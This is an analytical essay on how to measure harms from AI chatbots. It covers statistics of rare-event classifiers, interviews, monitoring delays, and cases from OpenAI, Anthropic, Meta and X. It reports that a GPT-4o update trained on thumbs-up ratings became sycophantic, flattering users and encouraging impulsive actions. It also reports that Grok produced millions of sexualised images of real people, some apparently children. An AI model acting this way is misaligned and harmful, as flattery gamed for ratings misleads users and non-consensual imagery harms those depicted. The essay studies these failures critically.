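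Sharma and colleagues think these figures probably understate the harm, because people who regret something may not return to tell the chatbot, and people who are still deceived feel no regret. That is plausible, but false positives could inflate the figures, especially for something this rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged one conversation in 2,000 would produce a rate of 0.05% even if there were no real cases. The same problem applies to OpenAI's estimates of users in distress.

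The validation result for the severity ratings does not remove this doubt. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human rating, but this is a lenient test when there are only four levels. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level for all conversations except the severe ones, which matter most.

The trend over time is also uncertain. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released two new models around that time, but the researchers do not attribute the rise to them, because different people may have started giving feedback or users may have come to trust AI more.

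A shift in topics can produce a trend like this without any change in the chatbot. Suppose 8% of conversations about relationships have the potential to disempower someone, compared with 1% of all others. If conversations about relationships grow from 5% of the total to 15%, the overall rate rises from 1.35% to 2.05%, an increase of about half. Tracking the rate for each topic separately would reveal this.

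Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential also received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average. This should worry any company that uses satisfaction as an indicator of benefit, because the conversations most likely to disempower people would look like some of the best. Users may enjoy agreement or want someone else to decide for them. They also give ratings early, before they have seen the results of following the advice.

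### An update that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o, then one of the company's main models, that turned out to be sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated tests of the model generally looked good before release, and that the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who talked to the model to judge its behavior, reported that it "felt" slightly off. They were not looking for sycophancy in particular, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI also had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

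OpenAI relied on the numbers and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Over the weekend staff monitored early use, user feedback and internal signals, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The episode offers limited support for qualitative judgement. The testers noticed a problem that the numbers did not show, but they did not identify it, and OpenAI could not tell from their unease alone whether the update would harm anyone. Monitoring after release helped to reveal the fault. Most clearly, the episode shows that OpenAI should have investigated when the testers' impressions conflicted with the numbers. The company has since committed to blocking a release on qualitative grounds even when the trial with users looks good.

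### How an indicator degrades once it becomes a target

The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, which made highly rated kinds of reply more likely. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably made the problem worse. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

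A useful indicator can go wrong in this way. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 80% of helpful replies and 40% of unhelpful ones, and flattery adds 15 percentage points to both rates.

| Version | Helpful replies | Flatters users | Thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | No | 64% |
| B | 70% | No | 68% |
| C | 60% | Yes | 79% |

If the company has only versions A and B, the more helpful one gets the higher ratings. But once the company trains the model to raise its ratings, they are no longer a reasonable guide to helpfulness, because training reinforces anything that raises them, and flattery raises them more than helpfulness does. The company ends up with version C, which is no more helpful than A.

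OpenAI also used thumbs-up ratings to judge the trial with users, along with other measures such as how much people used the model. A measure that has shaped the training is a poor check on the result, just as an exam is a poor test of students who have practised on the same questions. A company can reduce the problem by keeping some measures out of training and checking whether they move in the same direction as the ones it trains on.

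An indicator can also accurately measure the benefit to each person but miss the harm to people collectively. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp give the example of navigation apps that found each driver the shortest journey. The apps sent so many cars down local roads that average journey times and traffic in residential areas both rose.

Waymo's injury rate is harder to improve without preventing injuries. To do that, the company would have to conceal crashes, which federal reporting rules forbid, or move to easier streets, which the location adjustment should largely correct for. However, a car programmed to stop whenever it was unsure might have fewer serious crashes but block more ambulances.

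### Two measurements of Instagram

In its public report for the third quarter of 2021, Meta estimated that bullying and harassment made up five or six of every 10,000 content views on Instagram. Its researchers also surveyed users that summer, and their internal slides became public as a court exhibit (Meta, 2024). Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 14.4% of boys and 8.6% of girls said that someone had bullied them on Instagram in the previous seven days. The survey covered almost 240,000 users, according to *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, a summary by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate.

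Both figures could be accurate, because the first is a share of views and the second is a share of people. If five in every 10,000 views contain bullying, a teenager who views 2,000 posts and comments a week has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one case that week, assuming the cases are evenly spread. The survey also defined bullying differently. It included leaving someone out, which may break no rule and leave no post for a reviewer to find.

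Complaints gave an even lower count. Arturo Béjar, who had worked on safety at Meta, told the US Senate that 51% of users surveyed had a bad experience each week. Only 1% of those users reported the content, he said, and only 2% of those who reported it got it removed (Bejar (2023)). On these figures, Instagram removed the content after about one in 5,000 bad experiences.

The 51% figure also includes many bad experiences that were not harms in any serious sense, since the 22 issues in the survey included seeing too many ads, the app freezing and too few people seeing one's posts. But each person was asked about only five of the issues, chosen at random, so the share who had encountered at least one of the 22 must have been higher than 51%. The separate figures for bullying or unwanted sexual advances are more informative than the total.

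When Béjar testified, Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that surveys like this had led the company to create features such as warnings on comments (The Washington Times, 2023). Meta has since been more critical of the method. After a court filing revealed that nearly one in five users aged 13 to 15 had reported seeing unwanted nudity or sexual images, Claims Journal (2026) quoted Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, as calling self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic". Stone added that the figure came from a survey, not a review of the posts themselves, according to Shepparton News.

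This objection is fair if the question is how many posts break Instagram's rules, but weaker if the question is what happened to users. A reviewer can see that an image contains nudity but can't tell from the image whether a 14-year-old who saw it wanted to.

Meta's researchers also found a way to reduce the problems of self-report, by giving the survey to both ordinary users and a "holdout" group from which the company had withheld recent well-being changes. If people in both groups misremember in the same way, comparing the groups should largely cancel out the errors. Ordinary users were less likely than the holdout group to report disturbing violence but more likely to worry about their data, so the survey showed a benefit and a possible drawback of the changes.

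In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found Meta liable for misleading consumers about the risks its platforms pose to children and ordered it to pay $375 million. Meta said it would appeal (TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*). Among other allegations, the jury considered whether Meta had failed to disclose how common content about teenage suicide was, Lee reported for the Associated Press.

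### What agreement with experts can establish

Companies often defend an indicator by showing that human experts agree with it. ImpactBench (Archiwaranguprok et al., October 2026), a benchmark with simulated users and an LLM judge, does this more carefully than most. It reports that in 83.3% of cases, the judge agreed with most of the experts who reviewed the conversation. Cohen's kappa was 0.667, which implies that the judge and the expert majority would have agreed by chance in about half of the cases.

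This level of agreement is good, and many benchmarks have no such check. The ImpactBench team cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 16.0% used any statistical testing and 21.7% lacked a definition of what they were supposed to measure. The team also had its own experts rate how realistic the simulated users were. These checks support the claim that the judge can recognise a behaviour.

The numbers do not establish that the behaviour harms people. One metric counts it as harmful when a chatbot completes a student's work without teaching anything. Experts may all agree that a chatbot did this, but someone would have to test the student later to find out whether they learned less. The conversations last only six turns, so they reveal little about dependence that develops over months. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues accept that evaluators must eventually relate these behaviours to "validated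 human outcomes".

The same rate of agreement can also be adequate for one use and useless for another. Suppose the experts are always right and the judge errs in 16.7% of cases, whether or not the behaviour is present. If a chatbot behaves well in 70% of conversations, the judge would report about 63%, which is too low but still informative. But if a company used the same judge to search real conversations for a behaviour that occurs in one of every 1,000, it would flag about 168 of every 1,000 conversations, and at most one of those flags would be correct.

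### What interviews get wrong

Interviews are also measurements and have their own errors, though people who distrust these numbers sometimes treat interviews as the truth and check the numbers against them.

Memory is one source of error, because people forget minor events and often remember striking ones as more recent than they were. If bullies target 10% of teenagers in any given week, and everyone answers a question about the past week as though it covered the past two, the measured rate will be about 19%. Meta's survey offered "Yes, but more than 7 days ago" as a separate answer, which should reduce this error but not eliminate it. Accurate recall is harder in interviews that ask about the past year.

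People cannot report other events because they did not recognize them at the time. One survey question was whether people had seen anything false or misleading on Instagram. Someone who believed a false post would answer no, so the most deceived users would appear unaffected. Another was whether other people's posts had made users feel worse about themselves. To answer, users have to work out what caused the feeling. The Replika trial gives reason to doubt that they can, because people's own accounts in it did not match their questionnaire scores.

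Courtesy can distort answers as well. If the nurse who recommended a hospital's AI assistant was kind, a patient may tell the hospital's interviewer that the assistant was helpful. People may also change their answers because they fear losing a service or hope that a dramatic account will bring compensation. An independent interviewer who promises confidentiality can reduce these pressures, as BSR tried to do in Myanmar, but can't remove them entirely, because the person still knows that someone is listening.

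The wording of an interview question can suggest the answer. "How has the chatbot affected your marriage?" assumes that it has, whereas "What has changed at home this year?" lets the person decide whether to mention the chatbot. An assessor who has heard ten people describe dependence may also read it into the eleventh person's answers. A company can rerun a classifier on the same conversations with different instructions and measure how much the results change, but it can't repeat an interview this way because the first interview can influence the person's answers in the second.

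Unlike fixed questionnaires and classifiers, interviewers can ask what someone means. If a woman says that ChatGPT ruined her sleep, the interviewer can find out whether she stayed up talking to it or lay awake because it had taken over part of her job.

### Testing an indicator against people's lives

Medicine has long checked indicators against outcomes, and has found that an indicator can predict a harm and still be a bad guide to preventing it. Doctors accept lower blood pressure as a sign that a drug is working because trials have found that lowering it prevents strokes. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack seemed just as good an indicator, since patients who had them were more likely to die. But in 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that two drugs that suppressed these heartbeats made patients more likely to die.

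A study of an AI indicator would therefore need two parts, to test whether the indicator predicts the harm and whether the harm falls when the company improves its score on the indicator. The monitoring system for bad advice about medicines can serve as an example, again with invented numbers. The indicator is the share of users whose conversations the system flags, and the harm is that someone stops taking a prescribed medicine without seeing a doctor.

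In the first part, researchers invite 500 users with flagged conversations and 2,000 unflagged users who asked about medicines. Without the unflagged users, they could not learn what the system misses. Three months later, with the participants' consent, the researchers check pharmacy records and interview each person. The interviewers do not know whose conversations the system flagged. Suppose 100 of the 500 flagged users have stopped their medicine, compared with 40 of the 2,000 others. The table applies these rates to 100,000 users, of whom the system flags 3%.

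| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 3,000 | 97,000 |
| Share who stop their medicine | 20% | 2% |
| Number who stop their medicine | 600 | 1,940 |

Flagged users are ten times as likely to stop as unflagged users, so the indicator predicts the harm. It still misses about three quarters of the people who stop (1,940 of 2,540). The company could use it to decide which conversations to examine first, but not to estimate how many people are being harmed.

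The second part is a randomised trial, in which some users get a version of the chatbot designed to give less of the bad advice. Suppose this halves the number of flagged users, from 3,000 to 1,500. If the advice fully explains why flagged users stop more often, about 270 fewer people would stop their medicine (18% of 1,500), a fall of 11%. The trial would need to be very large, or limited to people likely to ask about stopping, to detect such a small change. If a large enough trial found no fall, the likely explanation would be that people had made up their minds before asking. The company should then stop treating fewer flags as evidence of less harm.

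The researchers should state in advance which results would count against the indicator, and check whether it works equally well across languages and age groups. They should also repeat the study after the company has spent some months trying to reduce flags, because the link between flags and harm may have weakened by then.

The same study can test the interviews against pharmacy records. If many participants say they are still taking their tablets but have not collected any for three months, the interviews are missing the harm too. The records can also miss it, because someone may collect every packet and leave them unopened, which only an interview is likely to reveal.

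## How quickly and how reliably each finds a harm

Even an assessment that measures the right thing can miss a harm. Assessors may talk to too few people or arrive too late, and a classifier may raise so many false alarms that the true cases are hard to find. Fairly simple arithmetic shows how likely each failure is.

### The chance of meeting someone affected

Suppose a share p of a chatbot's users have suffered some harm, and assessors interview n users chosen at random. Each interviewee has a 1 − p chance of being unaffected, so the chance of meeting at least one affected person is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

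| Share of users affected | Chance of meeting one in 60 interviews | Interviews needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

Sixty interviews are enough to find a common harm, but they are very likely to miss one that affects one user in a thousand. The table somewhat overstates the chance of finding a harm because it assumes that every affected person interviewed will mention it. If only half do, the 45% in the second row falls to 26%.

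Assessors rarely choose interviewees at random, and choosing well can greatly improve these odds. Suppose a harm affects 1% of all users but 10% of those who take several medicines. If 20 of the 60 interviewees come from that group, the chance of meeting an affected person among those 20 alone is 88%. Talking to people who see many cases helps even more. If ten pharmacists each know 500 different patients, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them knows someone with a harm that affects one patient in a thousand, provided that patients tell their pharmacists about it. This is one reason assessors consult charities and human rights defenders as well as individual users.

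But a sample chosen this way doesn't show how common the harm is. If three of the 20 patients had stopped their tablets, assessors couldn't conclude that 15% of all users had done so. Choosing on purpose also depends on guessing correctly who is at risk. Assessors who expected the harm among elderly patients, when it mainly affected young parents, could do worse than with a random sample.

### How late a periodic study is

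On average, a periodic study detects a harm after half the interval between studies plus the time one study takes. This assumes that a harm is equally likely to begin at any point in the interval, and that a study detects only harms that began before the study did. BSR's study in Myanmar took five months. An annual study of that length would detect a harm after about 11 months on average. The delay would range from five months, if the harm began just before a study, to 17 months, if it began just after a study had started. A quarterly study that took one month would have an average delay of two and a half months.

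These figures also hold only if the first study after the harm begins finds it. An annual study with 60 random interviews has only a 45% chance of finding a harm that affects 1% of users. Failed studies then add about 14 months to the average delay, bringing it to more than two years. For a harm that affects 0.1% of users, the average delay is about 17 years. Repeating the study more often helps, but choosing interviewees better may help more.

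### How much data monitoring needs

A monitoring system can update its figures every day and still take years to show that something has changed, because small numbers fluctuate by chance. The number of cases it needs before and after a change is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the old rate and p₂ the new one. The factor 7.85 comes from two conventional choices. At 5% significance, the test wrongly reports a change 5% of the time when there has been none. At 80% power, it detects a real change of the stated size 80% of the time.

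Suppose the share of conversations with bad advice about medicines rises from 0.10% to 0.12%. The formula gives a sample size of about 431,000 conversations for each period. A company that samples 100,000 conversations a day would need between four and five days to collect that many, and one that samples a million a day would need less than half a day.

Now suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to plan treatment for 200 patients a month, and the share who suffer a complication rises from 10% to 12%. This change is more serious, with four extra patients harmed every month. To detect this rise, the hospital needs about 3,840 patients from each period, which takes 19 months. Even if it has enough earlier records to know the old rate almost exactly, it still needs about 1,860 new patients, or nine months. Nurses who noticed something odd about the tool's recommendations could easily find the problem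 sooner.

Continuous monitoring is therefore fast only when patient volume is high or the change is large. If complications doubled to 20%, about 200 patients would be enough to detect the change, and the hospital could know within a month. Twenty hospitals of the same size that used the same tool could also pool their data and reach 3,840 patients in less than a month, although a fault that affected only one of them would then be harder to detect.

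### When most of the flags are wrong

Screening more conversations does not lower the proportion of false alarms when a harm is rare. Suppose a classifier screens one million conversations, of which 0.1% show a user in serious distress. It catches 76% of these, the same recall as Microsoft's detector for risky replies, and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest (a specificity of 99.5%). It would flag 760 conversations that show serious distress and 4,995 that do not, so about 87% of its flags would be false alarms.

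| | In distress | Not in distress |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 760 | 4,995 |
| Not flagged | 240 | 994,005 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |

The classifier rarely misclassifies a conversation, but ordinary conversations outnumber those involving distress 999 to 1, so only 760 of its 5,755 flags are correct, a precision of about 13%. A company that reported the share of flagged conversations as the prevalence of distress would publish 0.58%, nearly six times the true 0.1%.

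If the company knows its classifier's error rates, it can correct the estimate:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

Here the formula gives (0.005755 − 0.005) ÷ 0.755, which is 0.1%, the right answer. But the numerator is the difference between two similar numbers, so a tiny error in the specificity changes the result a lot. The table shows what the company would conclude from the same 5,755 flags if it had measured the specificity slightly wrongly.

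| Specificity the company assumes | Corrected estimate of distress |
|---|---|
| 99.4% | −0.03%, which is impossible |
| 99.5% (correct) | 0.10% |
| 99.6% | 0.23% |

People would have to label about 19,000 conversations that show no distress to measure the specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point. Reading a random 500 of the flagged conversations takes less work. If 13% of those do show distress, the classifier has found between 590 and 930 true cases. Dividing by the recall gives a prevalence of between 0.08% and 0.12%, which is accurate enough for most purposes. The weakest part of this estimate is the recall. Only about one in 4,100 unflagged conversations is a missed case, so checking the recall directly would mean reading tens of thousands of them.

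Trends in the number of flags can also mislead, because a small drop in the classifier's specificity can raise the total more than a doubling of the harm would. If distress doubled to 0.2%, flags would rise by only 13%, from 5,755 to 6,510. If distress stayed the same but specificity fell from 99.5% to 99.4%, perhaps because users had adopted new slang, flags would rise by 17%.

### OpenAI's estimates of distress

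These problems apply directly to OpenAI's October 2025 estimates that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that the company's chief executive had recently put weekly users at 800 million. On that basis, the two groups would contain about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

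To detect a rise from 0.07% to 0.08%, OpenAI would need to check about 1.2 million users in each period, a small fraction of those who use ChatGPT in a week. Classifying them accurately is harder. As with the rare signs of harm in Claude conversations, false positives alone could produce the 0.07%, if the system wrongly flagged one user in 1,430. A system with no false positives that found only half of the true cases would report 0.07% when the real share was 0.14%.

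Errors also accumulate over a user's messages. Suppose software flags a user whenever it flags any of their messages, and wrongly flags one message in 100,000. Each week, it would wrongly flag about 0.1% of users who send 100 messages, which is more than OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania. The company's estimates are lower for messages than for users, at 0.01% for psychosis or mania and 0.05% for explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, so measuring them requires an even more accurate classifier.

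OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can noticeably change such low figures, and says in a footnote that it must accept some false positives to find a useful share of the true cases. But it does not give its system's recall or specificity, so readers cannot correct the estimates themselves. The estimates are good evidence that many conversations fit the company's definitions, but weak evidence for any exact number of people in crisis.

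Because real cases are so rare, OpenAI also tests its models on conversations chosen to be difficult. On more than 1,000 conversations about severe mental health problems, the October version of GPT-5 met the company's standards 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI can detect a difference that large immediately, without waiting for enough real users to be harmed. However, the tests do not measure how often such conversations occur in real use.

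### Checking after every report

Frequent testing is another source of false alarms in continuous monitoring. Suppose a regulator tests each month's complaints for a change at 5% significance. Even if nothing changes, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. With weekly tests, the chance is 93%. The regulator could test only once a year, but it would lose the main advantage of continuous monitoring.

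Statisticians solve this with sequential analysis, a family of methods for data that arrive bit by bit. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) applies these methods to reports from people who believe a system has harmed them. The aim is to find out whether some group, such as young men or older Black women, makes up a far larger share of the reports than of the population.

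One of their tests works like a series of bets. For each group, an imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets that the next report will come from that group. Suppose the group makes up 10% of the people who use the system, and the regulator wants to know whether it sends more than 20% of the reports, twice its share. One possible bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.8 if the next report comes from the group and by 0.8 if it does not. The gambler breaks even on average if the group sends exactly 20% of the reports, because 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, and loses money on average if it sends fewer.

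If a gambler can't expect to profit from a game, the chance that £1 will ever grow to £K is at most 1 in K, however long the game goes on. Suppose the regulator tracks 29 groups and will accept a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm about any of them. It raises an alarm when a gambler's money reaches £290 (29 ÷ 0.1). It can then check after every report, for years, without exceeding that 10%. If the group actually sends half of the reports, the gambler reaches £290 after about 31 reports. The real test also adjusts the size of each bet based on earlier reports, which makes it quicker.

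Dai and colleagues replayed American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. With the reports in their original order, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Researchers later confirmed, using far more data, that young men were the most affected group. The test's speed depended somewhat on the order of the reports. When the team shuffled them 100 times, the test flagged a group within 100 reports in about 80 of the shuffles.

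This is impressive, but someone first had to decide to look at myocarditis. The researchers suggest that accounts of individual patients, which doctors published in early 2021, could have prompted that decision.

The guarantee also covers only chance, not the reasons people report. A group may send many reports because it suffers more harm or because it complains more readily. To conclude anything about harm, the regulator has to assume a limit on how much more readily the group complains. If a group sends at least 1.75 times its share of reports, and is at most 1.25 times as likely as average to report a given amount of harm, it suffers at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average rate of harm. If a newspaper campaign had doubled the group's willingness to report, the same data would be compatible with a below-average rate.

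A second example shows how much slower the test becomes when differences are small. Dai and colleagues used 2019 records of about 183,000 people whom three large US lenders had refused a mortgage, and simulated which of them would complain. They counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant had healthy finances. With 115 groups, the betting test needed an average of 403 to 638 reports at a threshold of 1.2 times a group's share, and about 4,600 to 16,400 at a threshold of 1.8, depending on who complained. The test was slowest when applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to complain, but the groups it flagged in that case had suffered the most. They recommend starting with a low threshold and raising it, which this method allows without extra false alarms.

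### Grok and the annual risk assessment

In January 2026, events on the social network X tested a periodic assessment that the law already required. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires very large online platforms, including X, to assess at least once a year the risks that their services pose to people in the EU. They must also do so before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. X's users can ask Grok, a chatbot made by X's parent company xAI, to create or alter images, and Grok posts the results publicly.

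Users had been asking Grok to undress women in photographs since at least May 2025. In late December, X introduced a button for editing images, and on 31 December its owner, Elon Musk, posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January.

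Outsiders measured the problem within days. Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a European non-profit, collected about 20,000 of Grok's images from 25 December to 1 January for *Grok Unleashed*. The organisation published the results on 5 January. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 53% showed people in minimal clothing and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. Two days later, Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that the researcher Genevieve Oh had counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over 24 hours.

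X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users on 8 or 9 January, depending on the report. On 14 January, it announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. A repeat measurement in AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) suggested some safeguards were in place by 13–14 January. But AI Forensics was still finding images of people who appeared to be minors on 19 January, and Grok's separate website and app produced far more explicit pictures.

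Estimates of the total came later, on 22 January. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to examine 525,000 images and conservatively estimated that at least 41% of all Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate also counted men and children, using a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 images in the sample were sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children. The group scaled these counts up to about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children. Because the sample contained so few images of children, sampling error alone means their total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and errors in judging age could widen that range. The two estimates of the overall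 total differ mainly because the researchers counted different things, but both show that the harm was very large.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual assessments had mentioned Grok as a risk. In one of them, X classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" because it considered its controls adequate. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system.

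An annual study could not have caught this in time, since nearly all of the 4.4 million images appeared within nine days and annual studies have an average delay of at least six months. Outsiders wait even longer to read the assessments. According to the European Commission, platforms have to publish their reports only from the second year the rules apply to them. The Commission designated the first platforms in April 2023, and their initial independent audits were not due until 25 August 2024, according to DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports*.

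But the law also required an assessment before launch. Any harm found then would have had a negative detection delay, and this one was not hard to foresee after months of similar requests. On 26 January, the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal investigation that covers whether X carried out this assessment. Vergnolle was still awaiting the outcome in December. If X skipped the assessment, the episode is evidence that a company ignored a trigger for assessment, but little evidence of how well assessors would have done.

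The case also shows the limits of monitoring. The outside counts were quick because Grok posted its images in public, where anyone could collect them. Nobody outside the company could count what people made in private on the website and app. Women were already complaining about pictures of themselves when the first count appeared, so the counts established the scale of a harm that its victims had already noticed. X had the data to see the surge on the first day, but a company can mistake such a surge for good news. On 6 January, its head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

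Annual assessments do better with risks that persist. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, a risk that Meta identified in its first four annual reports. The Commission's complaint, which Meta can still contest, is that the company analysed the risk poorly and that it remained largely unchanged from one report to the next. It is not clear that more frequent measurement would have helped.

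### Harms too slow to notice

Loss of skill, unlike a nine-day flood, is slow and hard to detect. A doctor who relies on an AI tool to read scans may gradually become worse at reading them alone. The hospital's records would show nothing wrong, because the tool is reading the scans. The loss would matter when the tool failed or was given a type of scan it had not processed before.

Many monitoring systems are poor at detecting gradual change, even when they record the harm. The earlier system for bad advice about medicines compares each day's count with the average for the previous month. Suppose the true count grows by 2% a month from its usual 30 a day. It doubles in three years, but the average rises with it, so a typical day is never more than a case or two above the recent average and the growth doesn't trigger an alarm.

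The company could fix this by keeping the original baseline and adding up a month of data before each comparison. The usual monthly total is 900, and chance moves it by about 30 in a typical month. An alarm set three times that far above the usual total would go off at about 990, which the rising count would reach after five months. A company can check the same data over both short windows, which suit sudden changes, and long ones, which suit gradual changes.

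To find a loss of skill, the hospital has to test people without the tool. If ten radiologists each read about 100 test scans unaided before the hospital adopts the tool, and do the same a year later, the hospital would probably detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 86%. (The formula gives 1,030 readings for each round, but more would be needed if some radiologists lost much more skill than others.) This periodic assessment is likely to find the harm sooner than any amount of usage data would. A delay of several months also does less damage here. If a harm builds up over five years, an annual test catches it early, but a harm that peaks within nine days calls for hourly counts or an assessment before launch.

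### What would settle the question of speed

A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same harms. Researchers could take harms that are now well documented, establish when each began, and compare when interviews or complaints first described it with when an indicator first moved beyond its normal range. For the monitoring side, they could follow the example of Dai and colleagues' replay of the vaccine reports. They would also have to count each method's false alarms, since a method could find harms first just by raising alarms very often.

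The records needed to measure speed and reliability are often missing. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) concludes that timely monitoring depends on better data about exposure, meaning how many people use a system and how much, and on more detailed dates for each incident. A count of incidents without exposure data is as hard to interpret as a count of crashes without mileage. Calculating a detection delay requires the date the harm started, but a public database may give only the date a newspaper reported it.

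Replaying known harms is biased because it omits those that neither method found. Running both methods on one product, with two teams that do not share their findings, would give some idea of how many there are. Suppose the interviewers find 20 harms and the monitoring team finds 30, with 12 on both lists. The monitoring team has found 12 of the interviewers' 20, or 60%. If it is equally good at finding all the others, its 30 are 60% of the total, which must be about 50. The two teams have found 38 between them, so about 12 remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The true number of missing harms is probably higher, because both teams are likely to find the obvious harms and miss the obscure ones.

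## Who is counted and who is missed

The two teams in the last example missed about 12 harms. The people who suffer them are unlikely to be a random sample of the public. Many will be people neither method reaches, such as those who gave up on a chatbot after a bad experience or never used it. The table compares how well four sources of evidence cover different groups. In the table, donated conversations are chat histories that users choose to give to researchers.

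| | Company's usage data | Donated conversations | AI interviews inside the product | Interviews and surveys that recruit elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What they can show** | What people type and the replies, but rarely what follows | The same, often over years | What people say about their lives | The same, plus accounts from relatives and professionals |
| **Current users** | All, except accounts the company leaves out | Volunteers | Those who accept the invitation | Those the assessors can find |
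| **Former users** | Their old conversations, if the company keeps them | Only if they still have their history | No | Yes |
| **Non-users affected by a decision** | Only through the deployer's records | No | No | Yes, but they may not know AI was involved |
| **Children** | Sometimes, under a false age | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, usually with a parent's consent |
| **People on other companies' products** | No | Yes, if the product lets them export their history | Only if they use this product too | Yes |
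| **Users of openly downloadable models** | Not if the model runs on their own computer | Only if their software saves conversations | No | Yes, if the assessors ask |

### Why analysing every conversation still leaves people out

Even a company that analysed every conversation would know little about the man with high blood pressure beyond what he typed. Asking a model to infer the rest is risky. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question demands an answer for every conversation, Claude will give one even without evidence. In its made-up example, Claude decides that a user dislikes running because the user asked for book recommendations.

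Linking each person's conversations over several months would show more, but it would also make people easier to identify. The appendix describes a pilot in which three outside research groups, including the Stanford team that studied how people work with Claude, each received results from about 250,000 conversations. Each study used its own random sample, and the pilot did not follow individuals over time, so the researchers could not have seen, for example, that one man asked about his tablets every evening for a month.

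The pilot also left out anyone who used Claude through a business account or through the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. If a pharmacy chain had built an advice service on Claude, its customers would have been missing. Microsoft's *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) has a similar gap. It used 200,000 conversations with the Copilot chatbot to estimate how useful AI is in different occupations. The conversations all came from the US consumer version between January and September 2024, so the study had no data from the versions that employers provide.

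Some people affected by an AI system never use it, so they have no conversations to analyse. When an official uses a chatbot to help decide who gets a benefit, the usage data contain the official's request, and the family that loses the benefit appears only as a case. The women whom users digitally undressed with Grok appeared in X's data as photographs. X could count the pictures, but the count could not show whether a woman had lost her job over one or was afraid to go to school.

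Openly downloadable models create a different gap, because people can run them on their own computers without sending anything to the developer. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) used a modified version of a model from the French company Mistral for an experiment in Copenhagen, because it kept students' answers away from any outside company. Mistral couldn't see the conversations, so it also couldn't notice if a modified model used this way were giving people dangerous advice. Where another company hosts the model, that company may have records, but the original developer usually won't. Data on users of mainstream chatbots is a poor substitute, since some people choose a downloadable model to avoid a company's restrictions.

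### Who is missing from interviews

Interviewers can talk to people affected by an AI system, such as a family that lost its benefit, or to their relatives, but they have to find them first. People who work nights, speak a minority language or have no fixed address are hard to reach, and someone in a crisis may have no energy for an interview. Others are unwilling to talk. A man who lost his savings on a chatbot's advice may be too ashamed, and an employee may fear that criticism of the company's new software will get back to a manager.

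People who do not know that AI affected them are harder still to include. An applicant rejected by a hiring tool may get the same polite email as one rejected by a person. If a researcher asks whether AI has harmed her, she will honestly say no. The researcher would do better to ask whether she has applied for jobs recently and what happened, then check the employers' records to find out which decisions involved AI.

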